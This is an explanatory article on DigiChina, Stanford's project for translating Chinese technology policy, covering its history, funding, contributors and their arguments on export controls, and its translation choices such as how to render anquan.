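# DigiChina's editors and contributors, and how they translate Chinese technology policy

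## How DigiChina formed, and who houses and pays for it

DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese documents on technology policy into English and publishes them free, with analysis. It began publishing in July 2017. Its subjects include cybersecurity law, data protection, artificial intelligence and China's drive for technological independence, and it works from laws, draft regulations, development plans, speeches and published commentaries. Graham Webster, a specialist in technology and US–China relations, is its editor-in-chief. Most of its translators and writers have jobs elsewhere, at universities, think tanks and consultancies. One of them, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University in the Netherlands, had translated Chinese media and internet rules for years before the project existed.

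### What DigiChina publishes, and for whom

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017, but two years later important details of how officials would apply it were still missing. Between 21 May and 18 June 2019, Chinese authorities released five sets of draft rules under the law or closely related to it, and DigiChina translated all five, as Tai and Webster reported in *DigiChina Digest* (2019), the project's newsletter. One draft required operators of critical infrastructure to go through a national security review when they bought certain network products. Another governed the transfer of personal information out of mainland China.

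All five drafts were still open for public comment, so readers abroad could use the translations to prepare responses. Such comments could have an effect, since, according to Tai and Webster, foreign lobbying and an American filing at the World Trade Organization had already pushed China to reconsider parts of its 2017 drafts on data transfers. The same newsletter pointed readers to translations of two Chinese statements of principle on artificial intelligence and described a 71-page Chinese guide to European privacy law, including where European and Chinese obligations conflict.

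DigiChina has since widened its range of formats. In June 2026 its home page featured a report on Chinese AI models with openly released weights, a lexicon entry on the Chinese vocabulary for "agentic AI", an essay on cross-border data rules, a guide to DigiChina's own work on China's main privacy law, and a DigiChina Forum, in which several specialists each comment briefly on the same document or event.

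Stanford describes DigiChina's intended readers as policy-makers, academics and people in the technology industry who need to understand China's choices. Some of them are in the military. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, recommends DigiChina to other China researchers in its *In Their Own Words* series and links to many of the project's translations.

Webster explained his reason for the work in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. He said that a person who reads Chinese can find a great deal of public material that explains what the government is thinking and planning, though he granted that the political system is often opaque. Yet people in Washington, he said, often claim that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because it is all secret. In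 his view, the obstacle is often the language, along with a bureaucratic style that many readers who don't specialize in Chinese policy cannot follow.

The Chinese Communist Party is secretive, but it publishes a lot because it cannot run an organization of 95 million members without written instructions that its own people can see, Creemers said in Leiden University's *Browsing Chinese policy documents with AI* (2023). He said documents meant for foreigners may well be propaganda, but white papers, reports and local regulations carry these internal instructions. Outsiders can read them too, though few do. Creemers called going through them "incredibly tedious work", and he had just won a Dutch research grant to screen them with AI.

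The argument has limits, some of which Creemers acknowledged. He listed databases that had gone offline and sources that Chinese sites now block in certain locations, so the public record is harder to reach from abroad than it was. Published plans also don't show what officials do with them afterwards, and Creemers still hoped to find out how local governments carry out national technology policy. The narrower claim that people abroad leave much of the available record unread is therefore easier to defend than "it is all there if you look".

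Webster also wanted researchers of any ideology to be able to use the translations. He told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that phrases such as "AI arms race", "cyber authoritarianism" and "decoupling" are useful frameworks for debate about China, but tend to prejudge how a huge number of separate developments will turn out.

### The forerunner: China Copyright and Media

Creemers had been working on much the same idea alone. During his doctorate and postdoctoral years, he compiled China Copyright and Media, a database of translated Chinese legal and policy documents on the media, intellectual property, ideology and technology. He did most of the translations himself, with some help from other scholars and observers. DigiChina says that more than 800 academic papers cite the database and that it has tens of thousands of visitors a year.

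Those figures measure use and cannot show whether anyone besides the translator had compared the English with the Chinese. When DigiChina took the work over, it labeled each imported translation with its origin. A note at the head of one, *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China (Revision Draft)* (2012), warns that the text "has not been edited, double-checked, or standardized" to match the project's own translations. The editors promised to mark any changes they made later. Unless such a mark appears, the translation is the work of one person, usually Creemers, and no one else has checked it.

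DigiChina took over only part of the database. The rest, much of which has nothing to do with the internet, remains on the old site, which Creemers keeps online as an archive but no longer adds to. The editors seem to have used a broad standard for what to take. For example, they took the 2012 copyright draft, which covers distribution over information networks but also includes acrobatics and comic dialogue in its list of protected works.

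### From an informal group to Stanford

DigiChina began as an informal collaboration, without an institution. Webster recalled that people at different think tanks, consultancies and universities all wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to outsiders. He was then responsible for Track 2 dialogues (unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts and former officials) at Yale Law School's China Center, and he said that he "was roped into what would become DigiChina". CISAC's *Graham Webster*, his profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes him as a cofounder, and the Leiden Asia Centre's *Rogier Creemers* describes Creemers as one too.

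The group then approached New America, a think tank in Washington, which housed the project in its Cybersecurity Initiative. DigiChina released its first publication in July 2017 and, later that year, the first complete English translation of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), the Chinese State Council's plan for AI up to 2030. When New America announced the project's first large grant in June 2018, Webster was coordinating editor, and DigiChina had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organisations. New America wrote that the project had "emerged organically" from among people who already studied Chinese technology.

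A year later, on 6 June 2019, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance. Ian Wallace, who directed the Cybersecurity Initiative, said his organisation was proud of the project but had recognised that DigiChina "needed a university partner" to achieve its potential. Stanford launched the programme the same day, as part of its Cyber Policy Center, which was also new. Webster later said Stanford suited the project partly because of its strength in Chinese studies.

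Webster brought DigiChina to Stanford in 2019, the year CISAC gives for the move, but Stanford and New America ran it together for almost two years. New work began to appear at Stanford in March 2021, and Stanford republished the archive going back to 2017 that October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). The editors have since corrected and updated only the Stanford versions, so the early translations on New America's site may be out of date.

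A third institution, the Leiden Asia Centre, was already a partner in the New America years. This research centre at Creemers's university helped to produce the newsletter, and its staff and students contributed to publications. *China's Role in Cyber Security*, the centre's description of a research project for Dutch and European policy-makers, includes a plan to build a database with DigiChina of translated laws and speeches on Chinese cyber policy. Creemers directed the centre's work on China and global cybersecurity from 2019 to 2023, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs paid for it. That work was closely tied to DigiChina, but the centre has not stated whether any of the ministry's money went into the translations.

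In July 2024 Kooperation international, a German portal on research cooperation, carried a description of DigiChina that placed it in the Cyber Policy Center and mentioned continuing partnerships with Leiden and with New America, its "former home". By August 2026 DigiChina described itself only as a Stanford project within the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, and no longer mentioned either partner or the Cyber Policy Center. Webster's profile of June 2026 placed the project at CISAC. The programme probably moved from one Stanford centre to another under the same parent, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. It is less clear whether the partnerships formally ended. Creemers's cybersecurity project at the Leiden centre had finished in 2023, which may be the only reason DigiChina stopped mentioning them.

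### The money

DigiChina's first large grant came in June 2018, when the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint research effort and philanthropic fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave it $250,000. The initiative's director, Hwang, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum" because people lacked access to what the Chinese government and others had actually published. The grant was meant to pay for many more AI publications. At the time DigiChina had three: the AIDP translation with its commentary, a shorter-term government plan for AI up to 2020, and excerpts from a white paper on technical standards.

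After the move to Stanford, the Ford Foundation became DigiChina's main supporter. It gave the Cyber Policy Center $350,000 for July 2020 to June 2022, which it records as core support for DigiChina. Webster said the grant would "keep the lights on for two years" and let the project build its open-access collection, but that adding in-house editors and researchers would require more fundraising. At $175,000 a year, the grant could cover an editor or two at an American university and some running costs, but not a staff of translators.

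DigiChina's funding is harder to trace after June 2022. The project still named Ford as its major funder in August 2026. The Ford Foundation gave Stanford's CISAC $485,000, for September 2024 to August 2026, to encourage better-informed policy on advanced technology in China. This grant is probably linked to DigiChina, because the subject matches and Webster's profile places the project at CISAC, but Ford's description of the grant does not name it. It is also unclear what funded DigiChina in the two years between the grants, or what has replaced the second grant since it ended.

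### A small desk and other people's time

DigiChina can run on budgets of this size only because it does not employ most of the people who do its work. It describes Webster, a research scholar at Stanford who coordinates and edits from there, as the leader of "an inter-organization network of specialists". Someone else pays for the contributors' expertise, and often for their working hours. Webster told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that DigiChina owed a great deal to the time and expertise of staff at other organisations, and that he hoped the network would become a resource for them and their colleagues in return. He also consulted other experts, in China and elsewhere, when the group needed more context.

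The arrangement gives a small project access to lawyers, industry analysts and professors it could never hire. But it also makes the project dependent on contributors whose employers can change priorities, and nobody at Stanford can order these contributors to finish a translation by a deadline.

No published source shows whether the translators were paid, from the grants or otherwise. Writing as a funder in 2018, Hwang mentioned "volunteer translators and subject matter experts", but that was on the day of the project's first large grant, so it is weak evidence of what happened once the money arrived. The description also doesn't fit every contributor. An analyst who translates a regulation during office hours, with an employer's approval, draws a salary for it even if DigiChina pays nothing. Neither Stanford nor DigiChina has stated the terms for student editors.

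DigiChina's network more than tripled in a little over two years, from 12 scholars in June 2018 to more than 40 contributors by the time of Webster's Stanford interview, in which he also cited more than 80 publications. Stanford did not date the interview, but it took place between July 2020 and the American election that November, because Webster already had the Ford grant and looked ahead to either "a second Trump Administration or a Biden Administration." These figures are running totals, so someone who helped with one translation in 2017 still counts in 2020. The number of people at work in any given month was surely much smaller.

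DigiChina's core editorial staff has stayed very small. In April 2026 the masthead on its *People* page listed only Webster, as editor-in-chief, and Johanna Costigan, as editor-at-large. Costigan, a writer and researcher on Chinese technology, was previously managing editor. According to DigiChina, she has also edited for the United Nations, the Asia Society Policy Institute and several other organisations, and writes her own newsletter. DigiChina also lists a student editor, Yongjia Chen, who is a master's student in international policy at Stanford. An earlier student editor, Tianyu Fang, wrote issues of the project's newsletter with Webster in early 2023.

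With so few people, DigiChina has published at an uneven pace. Its newsletter archive has six posts from 2023, two from 2024 and two from the first five months of 2025. This is a rough measure, because the newsletter announces only some of the project's work. The home page also suggests an uneven pace, since in June 2026 its newest item was a report on openly released Chinese AI models, published six months earlier on 16 December 2025.

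## The main members, their careers and their policy arguments

Webster, Creemers, Paul Triolo, Samm Sacks, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote much of DigiChina's early analysis. CISAC calls Webster a cofounder, and Leiden University calls Creemers one in his staff profile. DigiChina does not use the word in its profiles of the other four, although Triolo, Sacks and Kania were all writing for the project by September 2017.

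### Webster: plans are not results

Webster studied journalism and international studies at Northwestern University and East Asian studies at Harvard, where he took a master's degree. He once reported on technology from Beijing for CNET News. According to DigiChina, he worked at Yale Law School from 2012 to 2017, where he also taught and wrote about the South China Sea and the law of the sea. As of 2026, he is a research scholar at Stanford and DigiChina's editor-in-chief.

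Webster made his fullest policy argument in June 2018, before a commission that advises Congress on China. Webster (2018), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that the United States could not stop China's drive for its own technology base, and that trying to would be "akin to fighting gravity". Chinese leaders see dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger to the regime, and they also want better-paid industries as wages rise. Washington could, however, influence the form the drive took. As an example of this going badly, Webster noted that the Commerce Department had just cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components, which in his view confirmed to Beijing that it had to make its own.

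He also warned the commission against reading Chinese plans as forecasts. He said the AIDP's drafters knew that technology or markets might change what counted as success, and that high-tech targets set more than a few years ahead were unlikely to rest on realistic estimates. He added that foreign demands for China to drop a famous plan would probably strengthen public support for it. He advised officials to monitor and respond to concrete achievements.

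Webster also treated the Chinese government as many actors rather than one. In June 2017 Ni Guangnan, a prominent engineer who had long wanted a Chinese operating system, called on government customers to stop buying a version of Windows 10 that Microsoft had built for them with a Chinese state company. A few days later an engineer at a quasi-governmental testing centre publicly defended Microsoft's approach. Webster argued that outsiders can use disagreements like this to see where a policy might still change.

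His later objection to phrases such as "AI arms race" is consistent with his testimony, in which he told the commission that not every Chinese achievement is an American loss. He also wanted the government to "police practices, not peoples", partly because officials who focus on one nationality may miss risks from another.

The advice to look at achievements is no longer as reassuring as it was in 2018. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a 2026 essay in favour of strict export controls, puts Chinese models at nearly thirty per cent of the world's use of open-source AI. The figure doesn't show whether the AIDP brought this about, but it would have surprised anyone who dismissed the plan as mere aspiration.

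### Creemers: the law and the "Smart State"

Creemers studied sinology and international relations before earning a doctorate in law. At DigiChina, he applied his legal training to Chinese rules and brought an interest in the Party ideology behind them, which DigiChina lists among his research fields. Leiden's undated profile lists him as an assistant professor of modern Chinese studies.

In 2017 Creemers won a Dutch research council grant for "The Smart State", a project on big data, AI and the law in China. It studies how Chinese officials use data to adapt the state to new problems and run a more effective administration. On this approach, government data systems are part of administrative reform as well as control, and the documents that set them up are worth reading to learn which problems officials hope to fix. The project therefore relies on the Party's written instructions, a source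 whose limits he has acknowledged.

### Sacks, Laskai and the "small yard, high fence"

Sacks studied Chinese literature at Brown University and international relations at Yale, and was a Fulbright scholar in Beijing. She worked as an analyst and Chinese linguist in the US intelligence community, led analysis of China's technology sector at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and then launched an industrial cybersecurity business in Asia for Siemens. Her DigiChina profile lists her as a senior editor, a fellow at New America and a senior fellow at Yale's China centre. She is probably no longer a senior editor, since she is not on the April 2026 masthead.

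She specialises in the movement of data across borders. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" inside mainland China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. In 2017 Sacks, Triolo and Webster argued against assuming the worst about these rules, because Chinese officials were still fighting over them. Their evidence, as Webster retold it, included a post from a Chinese government social media account conceding that two key regulations were still under revision and the controversy was unresolved. The post followed a US complaint at the World Trade Organization.

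Laskai came from research and journalism. After graduating from Swarthmore College, he was a lead researcher at Danwei, which the Hinrich Foundation's *Lorand Laskai* describes as the research arm of the Financial Times in Beijing. He moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, then became a visiting researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a law student at Yale. His current post is unclear. The latest dated profile, which ChinaFile updated in May 2021, lists him at Yale, and DigiChina also lists him as a student, though he has presumably graduated since.

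In late 2018 Sacks and Laskai wrote *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage* for Foreign Affairs. They opposed "decoupling", the Trump administration's apparent plan to separate the American and Chinese technology sectors, arguing that the two were too intertwined to separate. American and Chinese companies were jointly testing 5G equipment, and Xilinx, an American chip company, had just bought a leading Beijing AI start-up. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel spent their large profits from China on research, so a ban on sales would also deprive the United States of some future technology.

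Sacks and Laskai welcomed a new law that widened government screening of Chinese investment, but thought officials could not possibly vet every Chinese investor. They argued that officials should first decide which technologies mattered most to national security, and where China was furthest behind and so most likely to steal. Officials should then protect only a few technologies, but protect them aggressively. Sacks and Laskai called this approach "small yard, high fence", a phrase they credited to Robert Gates, a former defence secretary.

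The article never lists what belongs in the yard. Advanced chips would meet both of its tests, since they are important to the military and China was well behind. But the article also cites chip companies' Chinese revenue as a reason to keep trading, so supporters and opponents of the later chip controls could each quote it.

Four years later, the phrase described government policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard", which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains as cutting off access only to advanced technology with military relevance. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the 2022 chip export controls as the first application of the doctrine. There is no sign that Sullivan got the phrase from Sacks and Laskai. They had taken it from Gates, so Sullivan could easily have come across it elsewhere.

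Sullivan also used export controls for a more ambitious aim. Kilcrease, in *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*, traces the phrase to an older idea, that the United States could sell China most civilian technology so long as it stayed one to two generations ahead. Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible", words that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, quoted at the end of his time in office. In a September 2022 speech quoted by Steinfeld (2025), he said export controls could be "a new strategic asset" as well as a preventative tool. A fixed margin allows older products to go on sale as newer ones appear, whereas officials seeking the largest possible lead have no obvious point at which to stop adding to the list.

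Early in 2025, some former officials expected President Trump to prefer decoupling to any "small yard" approach, according to a trade-press report cited by Mastanduno (2025). But his administration later allowed licences for Nvidia to sell two AI chips to China, the H20 and the more powerful H200.

### Kania and Laskai on military-civil fusion

Elsa Kania is the network's specialist on the Chinese military. DigiChina's *Elsa Kania* lists her field as Chinese military thinking on unmanned systems, artificial intelligence and quantum technologies. She studied at Harvard College, was a Boren Scholar in Beijing, and became known in 2017 for *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report on AI and China's future military power. Since 2019 she has combined doctoral research at Harvard with many fellowships, including posts at CSET, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and a US Defense Department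 study centre in Honolulu. CNAS's *Elsa B. Kania* listed her in April 2026 as an adjunct senior fellow there, with a Harvard doctorate expected in autumn 2025. The Women's Media Center's undated *Elsa B. Kania* describes the CNAS post as a former one, but that profile is probably older than CNAS's because it also describes her dissertation as future work.

Her best-known work with Laskai concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies. In 2018 Laskai had written that Beijing was moving fusion to the centre of its cybersecurity agenda (articles listed in Jamestown Foundation, *Lorand Laskai*). By 2020 American officials were using the policy to justify visa bans and the exclusion of Huawei. Kania and Laskai thought many of these officials had misunderstood it, and replied in a CNAS policy brief, *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion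 Strategy* (2021).

Chinese leaders had been attempting something similar since the early 1980s, they wrote, so Xi Jinping did not invent the policy. Earlier efforts had little success because state-owned arms makers kept their monopolies and private companies found military licensing slow and civilian customers more profitable. Xi's attention to fusion was therefore a sign of how badly those efforts had gone. More than 35 investment funds had announced over $68.5 billion for fusion, but some had not spent all they raised, and some may have claimed money they never had. Only a limited share of high-tech companies openly worked for the military. Chinese experts looked to the United States as the country with the most "fusion."

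Kania and Laskai still thought Washington had reason to worry, because Chinese companies had acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. But a May 2020 executive order on student visas defined military-civil fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. They thought this definition confused a domestic reform with theft, and that the two needed different remedies.

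In *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (Defense One, 2021), they proposed using profit as an incentive. The United States should punish illicit conduct under clear rules and offer easier market access to Chinese companies that stay out of military work and open their ownership to inspection. The idea is attractive, but they acknowledge that the Chinese party-state needs no law to make a company hand over technology. A company could therefore qualify honestly for easier access and still be unable to refuse the army a year later.

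Laskai had also grown stricter. In 2018 he and Sacks wrote that a Party office inside a Chinese company was a routine condition of doing business and didn't necessarily point to military research. The 2021 article counts an internal Party secretary as a "red flag" that calls for closer scrutiny. The positions are compatible, since extra scrutiny is not a ban, but the later one would put a very large number of ordinary companies under suspicion.

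Kania's emphasis has also changed. In 2021 she described military-civil fusion as "primarily aspirational". Two years later, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania 2023), she told the same commission Webster had addressed that the United States must recognise fusion as a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and then overtake it. By July 2025, in an interview for *China's Military Bet on the Future* (Minnich 2025), she saw "greater success" in getting start-ups to sell to the Chinese military.

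In the same interview she described the military's near-term uses of AI as fairly practical: processing intelligence faster, helping to plan operations, and matching weapons to targets. She thought the balance in drones might be shifting towards China because its factories can make so many. She warned that much of what Chinese sources describe is still aspiration, as Webster had cautioned about civilian plans, but she also saw "real progress".

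### Triolo and the case against broad chip controls

Unlike the others, Triolo has an engineering background. He has a degree in electrical engineering from Pennsylvania State University and worked for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. He then spent more than 25 years in the US government, where he analysed China's rise as a technology power, before founding the technology practice at Eurasia Group. As of 2026, he is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society. According to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*, he has also taken part in Track 2 dialogues with China that covered chips, export controls and AI.

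Triolo has criticised the expansion of the “small yard” at greater length than most. In his 2026 essay for the Asia Society, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argues that officials promised a narrow list but then declared chips, chipmaking machines, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology all vital to national security, which brought in whole supply chains.

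Much of Triolo's argument concerns where officials set the technical limits. The rules of October 2022 treated logic chips as advanced from the 16/14-nanometre generation onwards, though leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. (The numbers label manufacturing generations, and smaller means newer.) Nvidia designed a slower AI processor to comply with the 2022 rules, and officials tightened them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules. Officials came to see that the H20 was very good at inference, the running of AI models after training, and in April 2025 they restricted it too. Triolo takes this as proof that fixed technical limits cannot keep up with the industry.

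Triolo thinks the export controls have done a lot of damage. He cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the protected technology. He also blames the controls for Beijing's decision in April 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. He says the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the 2022 rules. He would keep export controls, but with a narrower list, regular updates and standing technical advice. He discusses, as one option, a sliding scale that would let companies sell higher-performance technology to China as the most advanced technology improves.

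The Asia Society also published the rebuttal, an essay on America's "technology siege" that names Triolo. Its central argument is that Beijing began spending heavily on chip self-sufficiency in 2014, so American controls cannot have created the ambition. But the controls did force Chinese companies onto worse hardware at a critical moment. The leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, reportedly gets about a third as many usable chips as Taiwan's TSMC from a comparable process, at 40 to 50 per cent higher cost. One Chinese AI company, Zhipu, had so little computing power that it cut new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier level. The essay favours tighter controls, with location checks on exported chips to stop smuggling.

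Webster's testimony partly supports each side. He said the drive for self-reliance was well under way before the chip controls, but he also thought that cutting off ZTE had strengthened it. The dispute is therefore about degree. Newer evidence comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which Triolo helped to write after a visit to Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin, another Asia Society fellow, found that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders and that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on foreign hardware, through partners abroad. Graylin judged that the controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that the companies have now organised themselves around the shortage, so further tightening would achieve less.

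In his 2026 essay, Triolo asks what the controls have slowed. Graylin gives a fair answer in his part of the joint report: they have slowed the supply of good chips, which makes models more expensive to train and run. Triolo is more convincing when he says that nobody in government has weighed that gain against the losses.

Triolo also differs from Kania on military risk. He calls military-civil fusion "a fairly vague and diffuse policy" of a kind that every military pursues, and thinks officials rely on it too heavily to justify controls. Kania and Laskai had also drawn a comparison with the United States. But Kania now thinks the policy is working better than it did. If she is right, its vagueness in official documents is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

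### Advising companies while analysing policy

Triolo's job raises the question of whether his clients' interests affect his views on chip controls. According to DGA Group's web page *Paul Triolo*, he advises technology and finance clients on political and regulatory matters in China and has worked closely with leading companies on AI. Some companies in those industries would gain from looser rules. The 2026 rebuttal places his argument in "a growing chorus of industry-aligned analysts and consultants", though it does not accuse him of writing on anyone's behalf.

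Triolo does not seem to have responded publicly to that description. The Asia Society lists his consultancy job beside his name, so readers of the essay know whom he works for. But its profile of him gives only the sectors of the companies that pay the firm, not their names, so readers cannot tell whether a particular proposal would help a particular client. The job is also part of the reason to read him, because it brings him into contact with people who make and buy chips. Readers can check his claims about manufacturing generations and the New York Fed study for themselves, but his judgement that the costs outweigh the security gains is harder to check, and his clients' interests are a reason to treat it with more care.

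The group has links to governments and the military as well as to corporate clients. Creemers's work on cybersecurity received money from the Dutch foreign ministry, and Kania has been an associate of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Governments and armed forces, like companies, have preferences about how people describe China, though these links don't discredit either researcher's work. Sacks has worked for Siemens and Eurasia Group, but her current profile lists posts at a think tank and a university.

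DigiChina members can look like independent sources when they quote one another. The 2018 article by Sacks and Laskai quotes Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, on how much American innovation owed to links with China. Both had already written with him for DigiChina, but the article mentions only his consultancy job.

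## How a translation is divided up, edited and corrected

DigiChina names the translators and, usually, an editor at the top of its longer translations. These credits, together with the footnotes and correction notices, give a rough idea of how members do the work, but they don't show who translated which pages or how closely an editor compared the English with the Chinese. The warning label on Creemers's older translations implies that editors edit, double-check and standardise DigiChina's own translations, though they did so unevenly with the AIDP.

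### Twelve days for the AIDP

The State Council released the AIDP on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is dated 1 August. Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania translated it, and thanked John Costello, a fellow in New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, for comments that improved the translation. They took responsibility for any errors and gave an email address for corrections. By contrast, the Beijing office of the technology agency NEDO declined all responsibility for mistakes in NEDO's provisional Japanese version, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017), and told readers to consult the Chinese before quoting the plan or basing an important decision on it.

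The four didn't explain how they split the plan, but most likely each took a block of text, because the wording and spelling vary between chapters. The opening chapters use "intelligent economy" and "intelligent manufacturing", while the chapter on the economy uses "smart" instead of "intelligent". That chapter and the ones on resources and organisation have British spellings such as "modelling", "programmes" and "research centres", while other parts have "modeling" and "defense". Creemers, the only one of the four at a European institution, may have written the British parts.

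Chinese official prose often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and English usually needs one. When the translators supplied a subject, they put it in square brackets, which shows readers that they inferred it. For example, in the passage on international competition, they wrote that "[China] must" treat AI as a matter of national strategy, where the Chinese has only "must".

The translators didn't always put brackets around words they added. In the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), they translated a sentence that has no subject as "China will actively participate in global governance of AI", without brackets. Earlier in the plan, they had translated a nearly identical phrase as an instruction, "Actively participate". A reader of the English could therefore mistake the later sentence for a promise to other countries rather than another instruction to officials.

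Footnotes are rare, and the only one in the AIDP explains "Hegaoji", an abbreviation for a state programme on core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), another translation of the plan, by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo, renders the abbreviation as "nuclear high base", because its first character can also mean "nucleus". Sapio's team kept the drafters' explanation in parentheses, so readers could still work out what it meant.

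### From "Next" to "New"

DigiChina first published the plan as *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, but the Chinese title uses *xin yidai* (新一代), "new generation". The drafters used *xia yidai* (下一代) for the next generation of supercomputers and social networks. NEDO's Japanese title also means "next generation", and We Count lists an English summary from the China Science and Technology Newsletter as *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*.

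By January 2018 DigiChina was using "New Generation" in another translation. In October 2018 Webster changed the title of the AIDP translation to match, and added a signed note at the top that describes the change and links to the unedited PDF. Webster otherwise changed only the email address, and one heading in the body still translates the same Chinese words as "next-generation".

The correction also did not reach every copy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, has "New Generation" in the heading of its web page on the plan but "Next Generation" in the introduction below. A Florida State University server holds the original PDF, New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which has the old title and an older address for corrections. The Stanford version still lists Webster's New America address for corrections, years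 after the project left New America. It is unclear whether messages sent there reach him.

### Separate editors

DigiChina divided the work more clearly in later translations. China's industry ministry issued a three-year AI plan in December 2017, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) appeared six weeks later. Triolo and Kania translated the plan, and Webster edited the translation. The introduction links to the Chinese texts of the plan and the ministry's release notice.

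The 14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatization, which a Party commission issued on 28 December 2021, was a bigger job, at 21,000 words in English according to DigiChina. DigiChina credits Creemers as lead translator, Hunter Dorwart, Kevin Neville and Kendra Schaefer as translators, and Johanna Costigan and Webster as editors. The translation links to the Chinese original and to an archived copy from 18 January 2022, so readers can still check the English if the original disappears. Judging by the archive date, the team probably took at least three weeks.

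An editor who did not write the draft is more likely than its writer to notice an unclear sentence. But an editor can still miss errors, such as "inintelligent network infrastructure" in the published translation of the industry plan. These three translations suggest a trend towards separate roles, but they are too few to show that DigiChina always works this way.

### Safety or security?

*Anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose between them, and four people can easily choose differently. In discussions of AI, English speakers generally use "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for protecting a system from attackers. The overlap troubles Chinese engineers too. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, argues that using one word for both makes it harder to read standards and analyse risks. Zhao proposes that academic and engineering writers keep *anquan*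 for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, while leaving official titles and legal terms unchanged.

The AIDP contains *anquan* many times. Six of the passages compare as follows:

| Chinese phrase | Where it occurs | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Aim for AI development | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
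| 安全评估 | Goal for 2025 | "security assessment" | "safety assessment" |
| 安全可控 | Aim for applications | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| 安全监管 | International cooperation | "safety supervision" | "safety supervision" |
| 安全监管 | Domestic oversight | "security supervision" | "safety supervision" |
| 安全性 | Technical standards | "security" | "security" |

DigiChina's translators added no note on these choices. The context partly supports "security", since the passage on domestic oversight opens with AI's effects on national security and secrecy and later calls for better cybersecurity. But the drafters also named employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. "Security" doesn't cover either of these, and "safety" fits them only slightly better.

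Translating the same four characters, 安全监管, in two ways within one chapter is harder to justify. A reader of DigiChina's English could conclude that China wanted to work with other countries on AI safety while concentrating on security at home, a contrast the Chinese text doesn't draw. The translators may have had a reason, but the inconsistency could also have come from two people working on different passages, or one person in a hurry.

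Translating *anquan* as "safety" throughout is more consistent, but it can mislead in a different way. Foreign observers use Chinese documents to judge whether Beijing shares their worries about advanced AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that inference. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and cites a pledge on *anquan* that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". Someone who reads only the English word "safety" can't tell that *anquan* might mean protection from hackers.

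The difficulty arose again in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts from a Chinese white paper on AI. The translation uses "security" in its title and refers to long-standing concern about "security issues", with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as the first example. Those fictional laws are meant to stop robots from injuring people, which most English-speaking AI researchers would call a matter of safety.

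Georgetown's CSET handles the word better. In its translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, a footnote gives both possible translations, "safety" and "security", and explains that the translator thinks "security" suits most of the text. For a later standard on generative AI, CSET chose "safety" in most places, even though the Chinese authors used "security" in their English title. Readers can see that a choice was made in each case, even if they disagree with it. DigiChina does explain vocabulary elsewhere, such as in its *Lexicon* entry on "agentic AI", which sorts out the competing Chinese terms, but someone who opens only the AIDP translation won't see a similar explanation.

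### What the checks catch and what they miss

The dates and sums in the headline targets of DigiChina's AIDP translation match the Chinese, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. But the four translators and Costello missed many smaller mistakes, which remain in the Stanford version.

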